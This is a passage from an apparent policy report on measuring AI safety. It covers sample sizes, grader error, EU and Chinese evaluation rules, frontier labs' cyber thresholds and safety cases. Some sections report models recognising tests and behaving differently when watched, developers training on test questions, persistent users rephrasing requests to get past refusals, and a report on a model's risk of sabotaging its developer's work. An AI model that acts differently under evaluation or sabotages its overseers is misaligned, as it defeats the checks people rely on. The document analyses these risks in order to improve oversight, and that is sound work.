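The calculation assumes that each conversation provides fresh evidence. If clinicians write 300 scenarios and a program rewords each one ten times, a chatbot that misunderstands a scenario will probably fail several versions of it. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of conversations in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 2,995 conversations are equivalent to about 1,576 independent ones. A clean result then supports a limit of about 1 in 530. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide.

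*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses a more exact method from the social sciences that estimates the correlation from the test results. At one extreme, when the conversations in each group all pass or fail together, each group counts as a single observation. The method doesn't work when a chatbot passes everything, because there are no failures to compare. The provider would then have to estimate the correlation from earlier versions that had failures.

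Running the same 300 conversations ten times each creates a similar problem. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of its guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The second is less certain, because a different selection of questions could have given a different score. Customers will write messages that nobody has tested, so the chatbot's provider needs the second measure.

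Providers should also say what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an earlier model, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt from these figures, but they also need the rate per response because users receive individual responses.

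### Mistakes by the grader

Two people who each spend three minutes on each of 2,995 conversations would need about 300 hours in total. Many developers use a language model as the grader instead. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, calculate how its mistakes change the pass mark. Suppose the grader flags a share *T* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *F* of good replies. When the true failure rate is exactly at the limit *L*, the grader will flag this share of all replies:

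*F* + (*T* − *F*) × *L*

If the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good replies, it will flag 1.089% of replies from a chatbot that fails 1 time in 1,000 and 1% of replies from one that never fails. Over 2,995 conversations, that is about 33 flags against 30, a difference that could easily be chance.

Feng and colleagues estimate the two error rates from a smaller set of replies that people have graded, and tighten the pass mark to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. The method suits looser limits, such as the 25% failure rate in their main illustration. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the provider should have people check every reply the model flags, which removes most false alarms.

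Missed failures are harder to find, even with human graders, because nobody reviews a conversation that both graders passed. The provider can measure how often graders miss failures by secretly adding conversations it knows contain them. If the graders catch 90% of these, the provider needs 3,328 clean conversations instead of 2,995.

### Users who keep trying

Someone who wants the chatbot to describe a method of suicide may rephrase the request many times, whereas customers who disclose suicidal thoughts aren't trying to make it fail. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the provider would need to reduce the chance of success per try to about 1 in 10,000. A person who learns from each refusal would have a higher chance of success than these figures.

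For this harm, the provider should measure how often a persistent tester succeeds within a set number of tries. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, so each tester's whole session counts once. Kaur also recommends trying the same attack on a model known to have the weakness. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the new model proves little.

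A model can reply differently to the same prompt. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), failures occurred about 5.5% of the time even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove most randomness. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a single reply matched the majority verdict on 20 replies for only 92.5% of prompts. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and recommended at least three replies per prompt. But a majority verdict is a lenient standard for safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request 14 times and complies six times would count as refusing.

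### Repeated runs and training on the test

A chatbot exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the provider runs ten tests with fresh conversations and reports only the best, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The chance is the same if the provider tests ten equally poor versions and releases whichever one passes.

The provider can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting them all. If it wants up to five attempts, it can require 99% confidence on each, which takes 4,603 conversations without a failure. The chance that a chatbot at the limit passes at least once then stays just under 5%. Testing again after a genuine repair is reasonable, but the provider should use new conversations, because its developers may have fixed only the specific failures found in the old ones.

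Training on the test does more damage than luck does, because the chatbot will pass every time and the result will look reliable. It can happen by accident when a developer collects training data from websites that have published the test questions. If the chatbot fails far more often on newly written conversations than on the old ones, and the new ones are no harder, it has probably learned the test.

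### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when someone is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. They measured how often each model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also reports test recognition in 37 open models.

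Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores do not show how often a model considers the question unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result. But they cite other experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signals of test awareness and its safety-related behaviour changed. A model might behave better in a test because it detects oversight, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

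Suppose the chatbot recognises 80% of test conversations as tests and never fails in those, but fails in 1 in 200 of the rest. Its measured failure rate will be 1 in 1,000, but its rate with real customers will be five times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the provider more confident in an estimate that is too low.

The provider can make tests harder for the model to recognize by basing them on real chats, with personal details replaced. It can then ask the model to tell the tests apart from real chats, and rewrite the tests that the model identifies easily.

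### A checklist from the EU Code of Practice

The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most capable models, requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code doesn't apply to the energy chatbot, but the chatbot's provider can use the chapter's definitions of these terms to check its own evidence.

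| Quality | Meaning in the Code | What the chatbot's provider should have on file |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free of flaws in method that could undermine it | The number of independent conversations and the confidence level; the chance that a good chatbot passes; every run, including failed ones; the graders' error rates; evidence that nobody trained the chatbot on the test |
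| External validity | The result is a suitable guide to behaviour outside the test | A list of differences between the test and real chats; the range of customers and situations covered; how easily the chatbot recognises the test |
| Reproducibility | Others can get consistent results with the same data, methods, code and conditions | The chatbot's version and settings; the test code and grading instructions; the result of an outsider's attempt to repeat the test |

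The Code gives examples of suitable evidence, such as "large enough sample sizes", but sets no minimums. A provider could therefore claim internal validity for a test with 300 conversations, and an authority would have to argue that the test needed 3,000.

External validity is the hardest of these to show. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real queries. A good score on these prompts is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond when a customer mentions suicide in a message about a bill. The prompts may still be good tests of deliberate misuse, since an attacker's prompts may also differ from ordinary ones.

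Reproducibility can conflict with secrecy, because a provider that publishes its test conversations so that others can repeat the test also lets developers train on them. Under the Code, providers can avoid this conflict by releasing test data and code securely to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

### China's numerical pass marks

China has gone further than the EU in setting numerical requirements. Companies that have to file a generative AI service with the authorities must submit a safety assessment. The national standards committee TC260 set out the method in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) kept the main figures. It is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, and took effect on 1 November 2025.

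| What the provider tests | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of outputs free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The provider also has to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96% of them must be acceptable. TC260 made the pass marks mandatory within its document but only recommended the sizes of the question banks. In the 2025 standard, the 90% mark is in the main text, while the bank sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods.

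The limit on unnecessary refusals is good for the same reason that the energy chatbot needs a limit on false alarms. Two assessors could also agree on whether a provider had reached 90% on a given set of graded answers. But the standards leave out much of what a release decision needs.

The 90% mark takes no account of severity. It treats all 31 risks alike, whether the risk is incitement to terrorism or a breach of business ethics. Endangering someone's physical or mental health is one of the risks for which the bank needs only 20 questions, or 1% of a bank of 2,000. A model could give dangerous answers to all of those questions and still pass comfortably.

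Neither document sets a confidence level to account for sampling error. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% would give at least 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 about 17% of the time. A provider would need about 916 to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%.

The bank contains questions meant to provoke bad answers, so a 10% failure rate does not mean that one user in ten will receive one. Nobody can calculate the failure rate in ordinary use from the test result. The prescribed method also doesn't require the tester to ask the same question repeatedly, as a determined user might.

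Providers build their own question banks. The 2025 standard lists, as a suitable safety measure, using a bank of risky questions "to optimize the model" and then testing again. It doesn't require the final assessment to use different questions, so a provider could train on the test questions and still comply.

In 2024 TC260 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help create biological weapons, but set no test or pass mark for these extreme risks.

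The list of risks also reflects the Chinese government's priorities. It begins with content that violates "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system. A high score therefore partly measures compliance with political censorship, and a buyer elsewhere couldn't treat it as general evidence of safety.

Missing the pass mark also does not automatically stop a release. Under the 2024 method, a provider that fails some provisions reports that it "partially" meets the requirements and explains why. The authorities must then decide what to do.

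### Whether companies will game any fixed mark

A published pass mark gives developers a target, and they may reach it without making the system safer. They could train it on likely questions, choose lenient graders or stop improving it once it passes. Dropping the mark would make gaming easier, however, because developers could call any result good enough. Keeping the questions secret, writing new ones, requiring a margin and monitoring the system after release each make the mark harder to game.

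The chatbot's provider already hides the test conversations from its developers. In July 2026 NIST (2026) set out a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment. The provider could go further and let an outside clinic hold the conversations and return only the result. The provider then couldn't spot a badly written question or a wrong grade, but the clinic could publish each set after retiring it so that others could check its quality.

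Hidden tests also become less useful over time, because developers learn something from every result. Both Chinese documents call for updating the question banks at least once a month. New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the clinic should reuse some old questions in each new set and check that the same chatbot scores about the same on both sets. Replacing 2,995 conversations each month would be expensive, and the clinic could reasonably limit this to major releases.

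A **safety margin** is the gap the provider keeps between the measured result and the limit. If the real limit is 1 in 1,000, the provider could require evidence for 1 in 2,000, which takes 5,990 conversations without a failure. The EU Code requires a "sufficiently wide" margin when providers argue that a new model is as safe as an earlier one, but it gives no figure. The provider should base the width on errors it has measured. It would need only a small margin if graders miss a tenth of failures, but a fivefold margin if the chatbot recognises 80% of its tests.

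Monitoring can show whether the test predicted real behaviour. Researchers at NIST wrote in March 2026 that pre-release evaluations are valuable but that there is a growing need to monitor systems in real use. If the chatbot's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the provider should expect about two failures among 2,000 disclosures in a year, and the probability of six or more is below 2%. Six failures would therefore be a sensible trigger for sending all such chats to human agents. If the true rate were 1 in 200, the provider would expect ten failures and have about a 93% chance of reaching the trigger within the year.

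This works only if staff find the failures, and some customers will receive bad replies before that happens. Disclosures occur in 1 chat in 2,000, so a random sample of 10,000 chats would contain about five. The provider can't rely on the chatbot's own alerts to find the rest, because the alerts are most likely to omit the disclosures the chatbot failed to recognise. The provider needs a separate detection system and people who regularly check what that system misses.

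## The safety test for releasing frontier models

The chatbot's provider could set a pass mark because it could stage thousands of conversations and count the failures. No provider can count how often a frontier model would help cause a catastrophe, because that would require knowing how many people will try to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well their targets defend themselves. Under the EU's rules, providers therefore judge these models mainly by their capabilities, and each provider decides how much risk to accept.

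### Article 55 and the Code's procedure

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" (RGPD, *Article 55*). They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article sets no limit on how much risk may remain after mitigation.

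Providers can use the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply, but it protects them less than a harmonised standard would. Under *Article 55*(2), a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, but no such standard exists yet for these models. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that its own method of compliance is adequate.

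The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out a cycle of four steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The provider always considers four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It also searches for others, and writes scenarios of how each could cause harm.
2. **Analyse them.** It gathers outside information, tests the model, works out the path from the model to the harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
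3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** It compares the results with criteria it set in advance.
4. **Add safeguards if they are not,** then start again from step 1.

The provider must complete the cycle before it puts a model on the market. During training, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen, such as after a given amount of computation.

Some of these duties are demanding. Testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities, with skill and tools at least equal to those of the attackers in the provider's scenarios. The Code gives 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks, such as retraining the model to remove its refusals. But the estimate in step 2 can be purely verbal. One of the Code's examples is "Probability: unlikely, impact: high", so a provider can complete the cycle without giving a numerical probability.

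### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

For each of the four named risks, Measure 4.1 of the Code requires the provider to define **risk tiers**, levels of risk that trigger set safeguards. The tiers must meet three conditions:

- The provider defines them by what the model can do. It may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave.
- They are measurable.
- At least one of them is a tier that the model has not reached.

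The last condition means that a provider always has a threshold it has not yet crossed. The provider also has to estimate when it will cross that threshold and describe the safeguards it would then need, so it has less excuse for improvising when a model is unexpectedly capable.

GPT-6 Astra may already have reached the highest of the three tiers for cyber offence in OpenAI's published Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level that matches the third tier. If Astra has reached that tier, OpenAI needs a fourth to satisfy the Code. A fourth may exist, since the published document only summarises the framework OpenAI gives the authorities.

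The provider must then add a safety margin that allows for improvements to the model after the assessment, abilities the tests missed, and attackers getting round the safeguards. Suppose a provider sets its tier at solving 50% of a set of difficult hacking tasks without human help. In the past, outside experts got scores 10 percentage points higher than the provider's own team, and better tools later added another 10. The provider should then treat a score of 30% as reaching the tier. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no method for calculating it.

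Under Measure 4.2, the provider may go ahead with developing, using or selling the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, the provider must take the necessary steps, such as holding back the model, restricting access or withdrawing it. It must also add safeguards and repeat the cycle.

Under this test, the company that wants to release a model writes the acceptance criterion. Two providers could get identical test results, but one might tolerate a 1% chance per year that its model enables a billion-euro cyberattack, while the other might tolerate only 0.01%. Both can define measurable tiers and explain how they use them. The first could then release its model while the second would have to wait, and the Code contains no figure for deciding which of them is right.

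The provider must justify its criteria, and the authorities can reject a poor justification. In this respect the Code is stricter than California's SB 53, which only requires a developer to describe its approach and follow it. A framework made up of general intentions would fall short of Measure 4.1 even if the provider followed it.

### The lighter route for similar models

Providers release many models that are smaller or cheaper versions of existing ones. The Code lets providers skip some of the work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk. For example, the provider doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, and it may not have to publish a summary of its report on the model.

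The provider has to show three things for each risk:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- It knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

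The reference model must have gone through the full assessment cycle, or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The provider must also know the model well enough to make the comparison, which normally rules out a competitor's closed model. These conditions seem to prevent a provider from approving a long chain of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, because a model that skipped parts of the full assessment cannot easily serve as the next reference.

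The exemption for older models is harder to defend. A model released in June 2025 can be a reference model even if nobody assessed it under the Code, unless there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another or complete the missing work on the newer model.

### Thresholds for cyberattacks at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

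*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports that all the group's members have published frameworks that name advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks differ in how clearly they specify when a model is too dangerous to release without more protection. The table compares OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and Anthropic's approach, which is split between a compliance document and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

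| Company | What triggers action | Evidence | What happens then | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tier 2: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Tier 3: it can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out novel attacks, without human help | Automated tests with preset scores, then expert attacks and outside evaluations | No deployment unless safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Whether the model has reached the tier, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
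| Google | One critical level: the model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | "Early warning" tests with alert thresholds, then expert analysis | Stronger protection of the weights, and a safety case before external release | How close the model is to the level, and how much risk its release would add |
| Anthropic | Tiers in the compliance document; the voluntary policy's table of thresholds covers other risks | Tests of finding and exploiting software flaws | Safeguards that the company chooses for each model | Whether the overall case for release is strong enough |

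OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, whose High and Critical levels closely match Tiers 2 and 3.

Two assessors could easily disagree about several of these triggers. OpenAI defines Tier 2 partly by whether a model automates attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, and experts may differ on whether a particular company network is reasonably hardened. OpenAI reduces the problem by setting in advance the test scores that suggest a model has reached a tier, but it makes the final determination through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how reliable the tests were.

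OpenAI has a good reason to let judgement override the score. A model may score high because test questions leaked, or low because of a fault in the software that connects it to its tools. A company that followed the score mechanically would sometimes release a dangerous model because of a bug. However, the same discretion lets a company explain away a result it dislikes. It would be easier to trust if OpenAI let experts declare a tier reached despite a low score, but not declare it unreached despite a high one. A model with a faulty high score would then have to take a new test.

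Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level. If they find that it is still far from that level and the risks are acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. This is sensible if the old threshold was set too low, but it means that reaching the threshold only leads to a discussion.

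Google also considers what other companies' models can do. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its own release adds little risk. This is true of any single release, but if two companies each offer a model that can plan attacks, each can argue that withdrawing its own would change nothing, even though withdrawing both would remove the danger. The company with the weakest safeguards would in effect set the standard for the others. The Code asks providers to study other models on the market, but it doesn't settle whether a competitor's weaker safeguards can make a risk acceptable.

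Anthropic takes competitors into account differently. Its current policy separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its risk reports, Anthropic also weighs a model's dangers against its benefits, so a larger benefit could justify a larger risk.

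The thresholds in that policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Anthropic explained in a post on SB 53 that its tiers for cyber offence are in its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Gallagher, those tiers have no binding safeguards. In practice, Anthropic has imposed strict safeguards. In 2026 it released one model in two forms, according to the model's system card. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk cyber tasks. Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. This was probably better than releasing or withholding a single version, because defenders could use the model's full abilities to fix software. But an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the published thresholds.

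Another gap is internal use. For cyber misuse, Google requires an assessment of the remaining risk only before external release, but the attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing internally. Google's separate rule on models that might undermine human control would cover some of this danger, because it also applies to high-risk internal use.

### xAI's numerical limits

xAI has relied more openly on numbers. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) promised "quantitative thresholds", and the version it published that August had included two. A model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. Anyone with the questions and a grading method could check either figure.

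These limits are more objective than Google's "severe scale", but they are poor measures of catastrophic risk. MASK has "almost nothing to do" with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The limit on restricted queries is more relevant, but it is lenient, since at those odds a persistent user would probably get an answer within 20 independent tries. The limit also doesn't measure how much damage the answer could do, so a model that reveals how to guess weak passwords could have the same score as one that writes an attack on a power grid.

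In its latest framework, of June 2026, xAI (2026) sorts the behaviours it tests into three groups: vulnerability to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities with both good and bad uses, such as offensive hacking. This is an improvement in one respect, because it separates a model's ability to attack from its willingness to refuse. A thief who steals the weights can often remove the refusals and still have a model with the ability to attack.

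### When nobody can rule out a threshold

Tests often leave a provider unsure whether a model has reached a tier, and some companies then treat the model as if it had. The best-known case is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with stricter protections called ASL-3, designed mainly to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it was "still evaluating" whether the model needed the protections. Opus 4 had done clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic explained that the closer a model comes to a dangerous threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

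This practice reverses the burden of proof, because the provider must show that a model is below the threshold before releasing it with fewer safeguards. Unnecessary safeguards usually do only modest harm. If Opus 4 was harmless, some biologists had legitimate questions refused and the company spent money on protection it didn't need. If the company had instead released a dangerous model with too few safeguards, it could have given a would-be attacker serious help.

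The practice works best when the next set of safeguards is ready, and is harder to follow when those safeguards are expensive or do not exist. Companies have also applied it inconsistently. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it was not as cautious about the model's autonomy. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, while conceding that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work instead of treating the threshold as crossed. Anthropic had already promised such reports for later frontier models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. The report covered much of what crossing the threshold would have required, which was an explanation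 of how Anthropic had dealt with the main risks of misalignment.

A provider could commit in its framework to apply a tier's safeguards unless tests have shown by the release date that the model is below that tier.

### A small safety case

Once a model reaches a dangerous tier, the provider has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Google does this with a **safety case**, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic and OpenAI do much the same. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, and OpenAI documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

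Suppose a provider wants to offer the public a model that can break into well-defended networks. It has decided to accept at most a 1 in 100 chance per year that the model enables an attack causing over €1 billion in damage. The figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 skilled people a year will try to misuse the model | Records of attacks on earlier models | The number of attempts |
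| The safeguards stop nearly all of them | 40 outside experts each spend 100 hours trying to obtain a working attack, and all fail | With 95% confidence, at most 7.2% would succeed, or 72 people |
| Monitoring catches nearly all who succeed, before they do damage | Staff stage 300 successful attempts, and monitoring catches all of them | With 95% confidence, it misses at most 1%, or fewer than one person |
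| Few of the remaining attacks would be catastrophic | Security experts estimate 1 in 100 | A chance of about 0.7% per year |

The result, 0.7%, is just below the 1% limit. The two statistical bounds both hold at once with at least 90% confidence, so the provider might conclude that it can release the model.

A reviewer should look for the assumption that would do the most damage if it were wrong, which here is that monitoring works equally well against everyone. Staff staged the 300 attempts, but a person clever enough to defeat the safeguards may also be good at hiding. If monitoring missed 20% of such people, about 14 would get through each year, and the expected number of catastrophic attacks would rise to 0.14 a year, or 14 times the limit. The provider could ask the outside experts to attack the monitoring as well, or restrict the model to customers whose identity it has checked.

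The case also needs conditions under which it lapses, such as somebody publishing a reliable way around the safeguards or the provider giving the model new tools. It assumes that nobody steals the weights, because theft would make both the safeguards and the monitoring irrelevant.

Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long used safety cases, with mixed results. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe. An AI company that has spent heavily on a model has an even stronger reason to assume that the model is safe. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and recommends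 that third parties eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded companies on how they identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, treat them, and govern the process. No framework scored more than 34%. The researchers found that companies generally don't set quantified limits on the risk they will accept. The criteria come from more mature industries, so a low score does not mean that a framework breaches the Code.

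Such scores also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with Measure 4.1. By July 2026, Anthropic, Google and xAI had published new versions. Anthropic had issued five since February, though some of the changes were minor.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall, but OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more varied outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Mistral came last although it has signed the EU Code, while Meta, which has not, rose from sixth to fourth. The index covers much more than the Code does, so Mistral's low rank doesn't show that it has broken its commitments, but customers can't take a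 signature as evidence that a company is careful.

### Whether companies should state a number

Critics want companies to set a limit on risk itself, as other dangerous industries do. In aviation, regulators expect a failure that would destroy a large aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. OpenAI's published framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but it gives no probability at which the company would refuse to release a model. Without such a probability, a company can call almost any risk acceptable.

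The companies reply that the science is not ready. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum says that setting cyber thresholds is challenging. Aircraft engineers can use data from millions of flight hours to estimate how often a part will fail. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI, and unlike metal fatigue, attackers adapt to safeguards. In the safety case above, one doubtful assumption changed the answer by a factor of 20.

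This reply is convincing about estimates but much less so about limits. Estimating how likely a model is to enable a billion-euro attack is a scientific problem, and the answer may be a very wide range. But a company chooses how much of that risk to accept whenever it releases a model. It could publish that limit now, together with its best estimate of the risk and the uncertainty.

A stated limit could still make a company appear far more careful than it is. The company might announce that it accepts only a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, then produce an estimate of 1 in 20,000 from guesswork. The rule would therefore need to account for uncertainty, such as by comparing the limit with the pessimistic end of the range of estimates. Many frontier models might then fail, at least until their providers had better evidence, which may be another reason companies are reluctant to publish a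 limit.

### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can challenge a provider's judgement. The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of the Office. It can demand documents and information. If the documents are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and even its source code. It can also require a provider to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

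If a provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can also make them binding and close the matter. For example, a provider might promise to keep its cyber safeguards in place until an outside laboratory had tested their replacement. Once the Commission made that promise binding, the provider could no longer drop it by publishing a new policy.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 of the Act applies the same 3% limit to companies that withhold information or access, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for these failures. For a company of Alphabet's size, the EU maximum is thousands of times SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation.

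Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets Article 55. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and that other providers can expect more requests for information.

A provider decides that its model is acceptable and puts it on the market without prior approval. The Office can then disagree, and it can act even without a numerical limit. But without one, it has to argue that the provider's judgement was wrong, and the provider knows the model far better than the Office does.

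The Commission need not announce its requests for information, so the public may see little of its early enforcement. Its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that it may open investigations quickly but take much longer to impose penalties. It opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers in 2023 but did not fine the company until December 2025, when it imposed €120 million.

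Staffing may matter more than the size of the fines. The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computation threshold within a few years, and supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people. A later report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

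## Security requirements before release

The safety case for a frontier model assumed that nobody would steal the weights. Security requirements exist partly to justify that assumption. They also cover the product, which outsiders may break into or trick, and the provider's test environment, which the model itself may break out of.

Securing model weights and protecting customer data need separate evidence. A company could keep its weights in a guarded data centre and still sell a chatbot that gives one customer's address to another.

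| What to secure | Main EU duty | Applies from | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the most capable models | AI Act, Article 55: adequate cybersecurity, which a provider can show through Commitment 6 of the Code | 2 August 2025 | A named attacker, the protections against it, and results of outside reviews and staged attacks |
| High-risk AI products | AI Act, Article 15: an appropriate level of cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | Results of attacks on the finished system |
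| Connected hardware and software | Cyber Resilience Act: no known exploitable vulnerabilities, among other duties | 11 December 2027 | A risk assessment, a list of components and a decision on each known flaw |
| Test environments | No separate law, but the Code calls for isolation of models | 2 August 2025, through Article 55 | Failed attempts to break out, and a tested way to cut the connection |

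The United States has no general equivalent for products. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and the FTC can act against false claims about security.

### Naming the attacker

A requirement for "adequate" cybersecurity means little unless it specifies which attackers to defend against. Commitment 6 of the EU Code, whose text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires the provider to specify them in a **Security Goal**. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the provider expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later.

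The Code defines a non-state outside threat by its resources:

- roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals
- several months of work and up to €1 million for the operation
- major attack infrastructure already in place, but no existing access to the company

The Code's definition is a good model for an objective standard because it replaces an adjective with a description that two assessors can apply the same way. Under that definition, a provider that can't keep out a gang of four people with €50,000 has clearly missed its goal, whereas if a company claims to be safe from "sophisticated criminals", nobody can tell whether that gang counts.

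The Code's definition specifies the attacker but not how likely the attack must be to fail, and a provider could hardly measure that likelihood directly. If it hired ten professionals to attempt the attack for several months and they failed, that single trial would rule out only success rates above 95%, with 95% confidence. The provider therefore has to base its case on the individual routes an attacker might take.

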